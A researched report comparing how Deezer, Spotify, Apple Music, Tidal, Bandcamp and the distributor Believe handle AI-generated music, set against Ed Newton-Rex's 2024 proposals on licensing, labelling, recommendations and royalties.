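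In *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, Newton-Rex praised the settlement's payment for training and opt-in for artists. He called its walled garden "hugely important" because it would stop AI music from competing unfairly on other services and keep it out of the playlists of people who, like him, don't want to hear it. In 2024 he was willing to allow licensed AI music on streaming services. He did not withdraw that position in 2025, but the walled garden protects musicians' royalties in a way that requiring AI music to be licensed cannot.

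He was probably too confident when he wrote that Udio would seek artists' and songwriters' permission, though he acknowledged that details were scarce. Universal's chief executive had promised not to license models that use an artist's voice, or that build new songs out of an artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* (2025) cites a commentator who took this to mean that Universal would not seek consent for other uses. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*, the Music Artists Coalition, which represents music creators, asked what share of the money artists would get, what would happen when a song's writers disagreed about training, and whether record companies would keep artists' settlement money to pay off old advances.

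Warner's November 2025 deal with Suno still lets paying subscribers download songs, up to a monthly cap, and pay for more downloads, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Suno's chief music officer later defended this approach with the slogan "Open Studios, not walled gardens", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*. Warner promised to ask artists before Suno used their voice or likeness, and to give songwriters control over AI remixes. Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal* noted that Warner would seek creators' consent only in those cases.

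Newton-Rex has apparently not commented publicly on the Warner deal or on v6. Under his 2024 test, a service would have to decide whether v6 is probably a licensed model. Suno says it trained v6 on data from its partners, including Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and on records of which of two versions of a song users preferred. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) adds that Suno used technical lessons and preferences from its earlier models, so v6 draws partly on models that Suno trained without permission. Universal and Sony allege much more than that. If a service believed Suno, it would have no reason under his test to ban or down-weight v6 songs, no matter how many of them people uploaded.

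He commented on Spotify's plans for AI products in October 2025, when little was known about them outside the company. He welcomed features made with artists' permission and offered as "a voluntary add-on rather than an inescapable funnel of AI slop", but told BBC News that "the devil will be in the detail". Spotify now plans to let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who opt in, for perhaps $4 to $5 a month extra, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Royalties would go to the artists behind the original songs.

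That meets his demand for permission and payment, but other musicians could still lose. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". If the pool stays the same size, somebody else must get less. If remixes added 50 million plays to the 1 billion in the example, a musician who has not opted in would drop from $1,000 to about $952, unless Spotify put another $50,000 from the new subscriptions into the pool. Spotify has not said publicly whether it will add money this way. It is also working on including remixes in playlists. If those playlists reach people who never bought the add-on, the tool will be less voluntary for listeners than Newton-Rex hoped.

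## How do the services' rules compare with what he asks for?

By December 2026 most large streaming services had rules on AI music, and some had gone further than Newton-Rex asked in 2024. None of the rules described here depends on whether a developer licensed its training data, the central distinction in his proposal.

### Deezer

Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public that his team spent two and a half years developing its detector, which looks for the frequency peaks that generators leave in a recording. Deezer says it can extend the detector to almost any generator once it has examples of that generator's output. In December 2024 it applied for patents on two methods of finding such signatures.

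Moussallam's 99.8% accuracy figure comes from Deezer's own tests, according to TechRadar's *Deezer just gave Spotify a great opportunity*, so an outside test would be useful.

The detector is also meant only for fully AI-generated tracks. Grimes's "Artificial Angels" opens and closes with AI-generated vocals, and TechRadar found no AI label on it. Newton-Rex's starting point, a label for any use of generative AI, would cover that song.

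On 20 June 2025, Deezer began labelling albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. It does not recommend those tracks in either its editors' playlists or its automatic ones. This is stricter than Newton-Rex's proposal because it also excludes songs from licensed models. Deezer does less than he wanted on royalties, because a genuine play of an AI song still earns the normal amount.

Deezer has sold the detector to other companies since January 2026. Simpson (2026) reported in *Deezer to launch an AI sniffer for users on all platforms* that the company later announced a free checker that scans playlists from 20 platforms, including Spotify. Deezer presented this as a first step towards limiting dilution, but the checker can only help if people remove the songs it finds. Deezer also plans to let users hide AI tracks from search results by the end of 2026.

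### Spotify and Apple Music

Spotify set out its approach in September 2025, according to Music Week's *Spotify cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists*. It banned AI imitations of a singer's voice without the singer's permission. It also announced a filter to keep spam, such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, out of its recommendations. For other AI music it chose voluntary credits, which a record company or distributor can use to state whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. The credits follow a format developed through DDEX, which sets data standards for the music industry.

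These credits give listeners much more information than the single AI label that Newton-Rex suggested. But Spotify began testing them only in April 2026, and they appear only if the artist chooses to disclose AI use, which someone passing off a Suno album as the work of a human band has no reason to do.

Spotify's AI Persona badge, announced on 11 August 2026, deals with that kind of deception. Artists can declare that their profile is AI-generated, and Spotify also looks for undeclared "photorealistic AI-generated identities", according to *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026). Users can report suspicious profiles, and artists can appeal. Spotify doesn't recommend songs from AI Personas unless a listener asks for them.

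The badge is about who the artist is, while Newton-Rex was concerned with how the music was made. It would apply to The Velvet Sundown, which has invented members and AI-generated photographs. But a real person who releases Suno songs under her own name and face would apparently need no badge, and Spotify could go on recommending her songs. A human composer who used a realistic artificial face might lose recommendations for music she wrote herself.

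Still, Spotify has moved somewhat closer to what Newton-Rex asks for. In August 2025 it told Michigan Public that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work", but a year later it was looking for artists that were AI-generated but not declared as such.

In October 2026 Spotify said it had removed 75 million tracks and kept another 50 million out of recommendations. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, called the 75 million "AI tracks", whereas Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) used Spotify's own word, "spammy". The difference matters because people can make spam without AI. Spotify had already given the same figure for the year to September 2025, so the 2026 figure may not describe new removals.

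Apple Music has come closest to Newton-Rex's demand on labelling. It introduced optional Transparency Tags in March 2026 and let record companies and distributors decide what counted as AI. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that on 20 August Apple told them the tags were now compulsory wherever AI had created "a material portion" of the content. The rule covers compositions, artwork and videos as well as recordings, and Apple plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label before the end of the year. *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple also has a tool for checking the declarations. Newton-Rex had asked for this combination of compulsory declaration and later checks, though "a material portion" is a higher threshold than any use at all.

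Apple also disclosed that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. This is a useful comparison with Deezer, whose low listening figures might result from its refusal to recommend AI tracks. Apple has announced no such refusal, and its figure is even lower.

### Tidal and Bandcamp

Tidal, a small service owned by the payments company Block, has changed its rules twice in 2026. On 29 June it announced that it would label wholly AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. The royalty change took effect on 15 July, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. (Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* gives 29 June for royalties and 15 July for the labels.)

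Tidal defined "wholly" AI-generated tracks as those in which generative AI had made every component. It accepted in its *AI Policy* that a song that was 99% AI-generated might go unlabelled, and said it would take no action over AI-written compositions. It said the rule was this narrow because detection technology was limited. Listeners could switch off all AI-labelled tracks.

Tidal acknowledged that people disagree about whether music from "fairly and properly licensed models" should earn royalties, but it made no exception for such music. Its rule is therefore harsher than Newton-Rex's proposal. Tidal also barred AI tracks from direct sales to fans. Zinstrel (2026) thought this excessive in *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*. Direct sales take nothing from the royalty pool, so dilution can't justify barring them. Unfair training might justify it, but then music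 from licensed models should be exempt.

Tidal went further on 24 November, announcing that it would reject and delete wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December. According to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026), the service had already tagged about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue. It expected to delete 29 million and reject 80,000 to 85,000 more each day. About 43% of deliveries over the previous 90 days had been wholly AI-generated, very close to Deezer's share in April.

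The ban will probably do little for musicians' royalties, because Tidal had already stopped paying for these tracks and 96% of those it tagged had no plays in three months. It may make human musicians easier to find. Boles argues that Tidal was able to move first because it was deleting music that almost nobody played, and that a service whose AI tracks earned significant revenue would find the decision much harder.

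Detection errors matter more once a service deletes tracks. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute, whose chief executive puts its false-positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal's figures imply a catalogue of nearly 430 million tracks, about 400 million of them not tagged as AI. If Tidal scanned them all, an error rate of 0.02% would wrongly flag about 80,000 human recordings. Exempting music released before AI generators existed would avoid most of these errors.

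Before the ban, Tidal offered an appeal form for artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". A musician who used a little AI, as the rules allow, would not fit that description, even if the detector had wrongly flagged her whole track as AI-generated. Boles found no mention of an appeals process in the reports on the ban and thought Tidal should publish one before it started deleting tracks.

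Bandcamp banned AI music in January. Its rule covers anything generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), so it bans some hybrid songs that Tidal allows. But the dilution argument hardly applies to Bandcamp, because it mainly sells music directly to fans.

### The missing rule on unlicensed models

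The table compares these rules with what Newton-Rex asked for in 2024. It covers the treatment of AI music as such, so it leaves out rules on fraud, spam and impersonation.

| Service | AI label | Checks beyond self-declaration | Less recommendation | Lower royalties | Different rule for unlicensed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes, if fully AI-generated | Own detector | No recommendations | No | No |
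| Spotify | Voluntary credits; badge for AI Personas | For artist profiles | AI Personas only, unless a listener opts in | No | No |
| Apple Music | Compulsory tags; visible label due by end of 2026 | Verification tool | None announced | No | No |
| Tidal, July 2026 | Yes, if wholly AI-generated | Outside detector | Only if a listener switches AI off | No royalties | No |
| Tidal, from 9 December 2026 | Ban on wholly AI-generated tracks | Outside detector | Ban | Ban | No |
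| Bandcamp, January 2026 | Ban on wholly or substantially AI-generated music | Unclear | Ban | Ban | No |

Some services outside the table also have rules on AI music. Qobuz, a French service that specialises in high-quality audio, announced its own detector in February 2026 and keeps AI music out of its recommendations. According to Music In Africa, YouTube may remove audio made largely by AI with little human involvement, or stop it earning money. Neither rule depends on how the developer trained the model.

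Until September 2026, distinguishing between licensed and unlicensed models would have made little practical difference on Tidal. The company attributes 94% of the tracks it tagged to Suno, whose models at the time had all been trained without the major record companies' permission. A ban limited to unlicensed models would have removed nearly the same songs. Suno then released v6, with licences from Warner and others. Tidal's ban covers v6 songs, but Newton-Rex's rule might allow them, so the two approaches could now produce very different results.

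A music distributor, rather than a streaming service, has applied a rule very like his. On 30 April 2026 the French company Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, began automatically blocking tracks made with unlicensed models, including Suno's. Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, told Music Business Worldwide that music from the models Suno had already trained was "illegal, and is going to stay illegal, for the foreseeable future", though no American court had decided that. TuneCore tells its customers that it distributes AI music only if the model's training data was fully licensed. The comparison with Newton-Rex's proposal is this report's own, and Believe may have reached its rule independently.

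Believe changed its position in September after making its own deal with Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026) reported that songs from Suno's new models became eligible for distribution. A rule based on licensing should work this way, because it gives developers a reason to get permission. But Believe is now Suno's business partner, so it's hardly a neutral judge of whether v6 is properly licensed, and Universal and Sony say v6 isn't. Anyone TuneCore turns away can also try another distributor, whereas a streaming service could apply the rule to every song it receives, whichever distributor sends it.

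Suno may have made such a rule easier to enforce. It said in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* that it had recently introduced audio watermarks and fingerprints that help identify its songs elsewhere. If every v6 song carried a watermark and earlier songs didn't, a service could tell them apart more reliably than by looking for traces in the sound. This would work only if Suno gave services access to the system and uploaders couldn't remove the watermark.

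### The case for caution

Spotify's main argument against a simple AI label is that AI use is "a spectrum, not a binary". For example, a producer might generate one backing vocal and record everything else. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, Spotify has also argued that labelling tracks or cutting them from recommendations could unfairly harm artists who use AI as one of their tools.

Zinstrel cites some evidence for the spectrum, an early 2026 industry report on people whose AI music had reached the charts. Of these people, 90.4% used Suno, but only 19% called their work fully AI-generated. They were describing their own work and had good reason to stress the human part. Even so, the figures suggest that rules against wholly AI-generated tracks may catch millions of songs nobody plays and miss many of the AI songs people hear. Newton-Rex's test would cover those hybrids, since it depends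 on which model someone used rather than how much they used it.

Spotify's argument works well against a label that marks songs only as AI or not AI. It doesn't justify making disclosure voluntary, because a compulsory credit could describe an AI vocal just as precisely as a voluntary one. Spotify's worry about punishing the wrong people, which it gave as its reason for introducing its spam filter slowly, is more persuasive. A mistaken credit is easy to correct, but a musician whose songs were wrongly hidden may never regain the audience she lost.

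Simpson reported that 80% of respondents to a survey Ipsos carried out with Deezer wanted services to label AI music clearly. Deezer advertises its own labels, so it benefits from that result. People also tend to favour more information when they don't have to give anything up for it, and the result doesn't show that respondents would avoid a labelled song or support a ban.

A better reason for labels is that listeners who want to avoid AI songs can't rely on hearing the difference. In the Ipsos blind test, almost nobody could tell the AI songs from the human one. Three songs can't represent all music, but the result fits a 2024 YouGov survey, cited by Bird & Bird, in which only one in five Americans felt confident of spotting AI in music.

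### His two predictions

Newton-Rex expected a streaming service that rejected all AI music to appear and do well. Bandcamp and Tidal partly match his prediction. Both were already established when they changed their rules, and both still accept music made with some help from AI. It is too early to say whether a ban attracts subscribers, since Tidal's had not yet taken effect in the first week of December 2026.

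He also predicted that artists would withdraw their music from streaming services in protest at AI. Independent artists did boycott Spotify in the summer of 2025, but according to Wolters Kluwer, they objected to co-founder Daniel Ek's investments in military technology. That technology was AI for weapons, not music, so the boycott does not count towards Newton-Rex's prediction. It remains unclear whether many musicians have left a service because of AI music.
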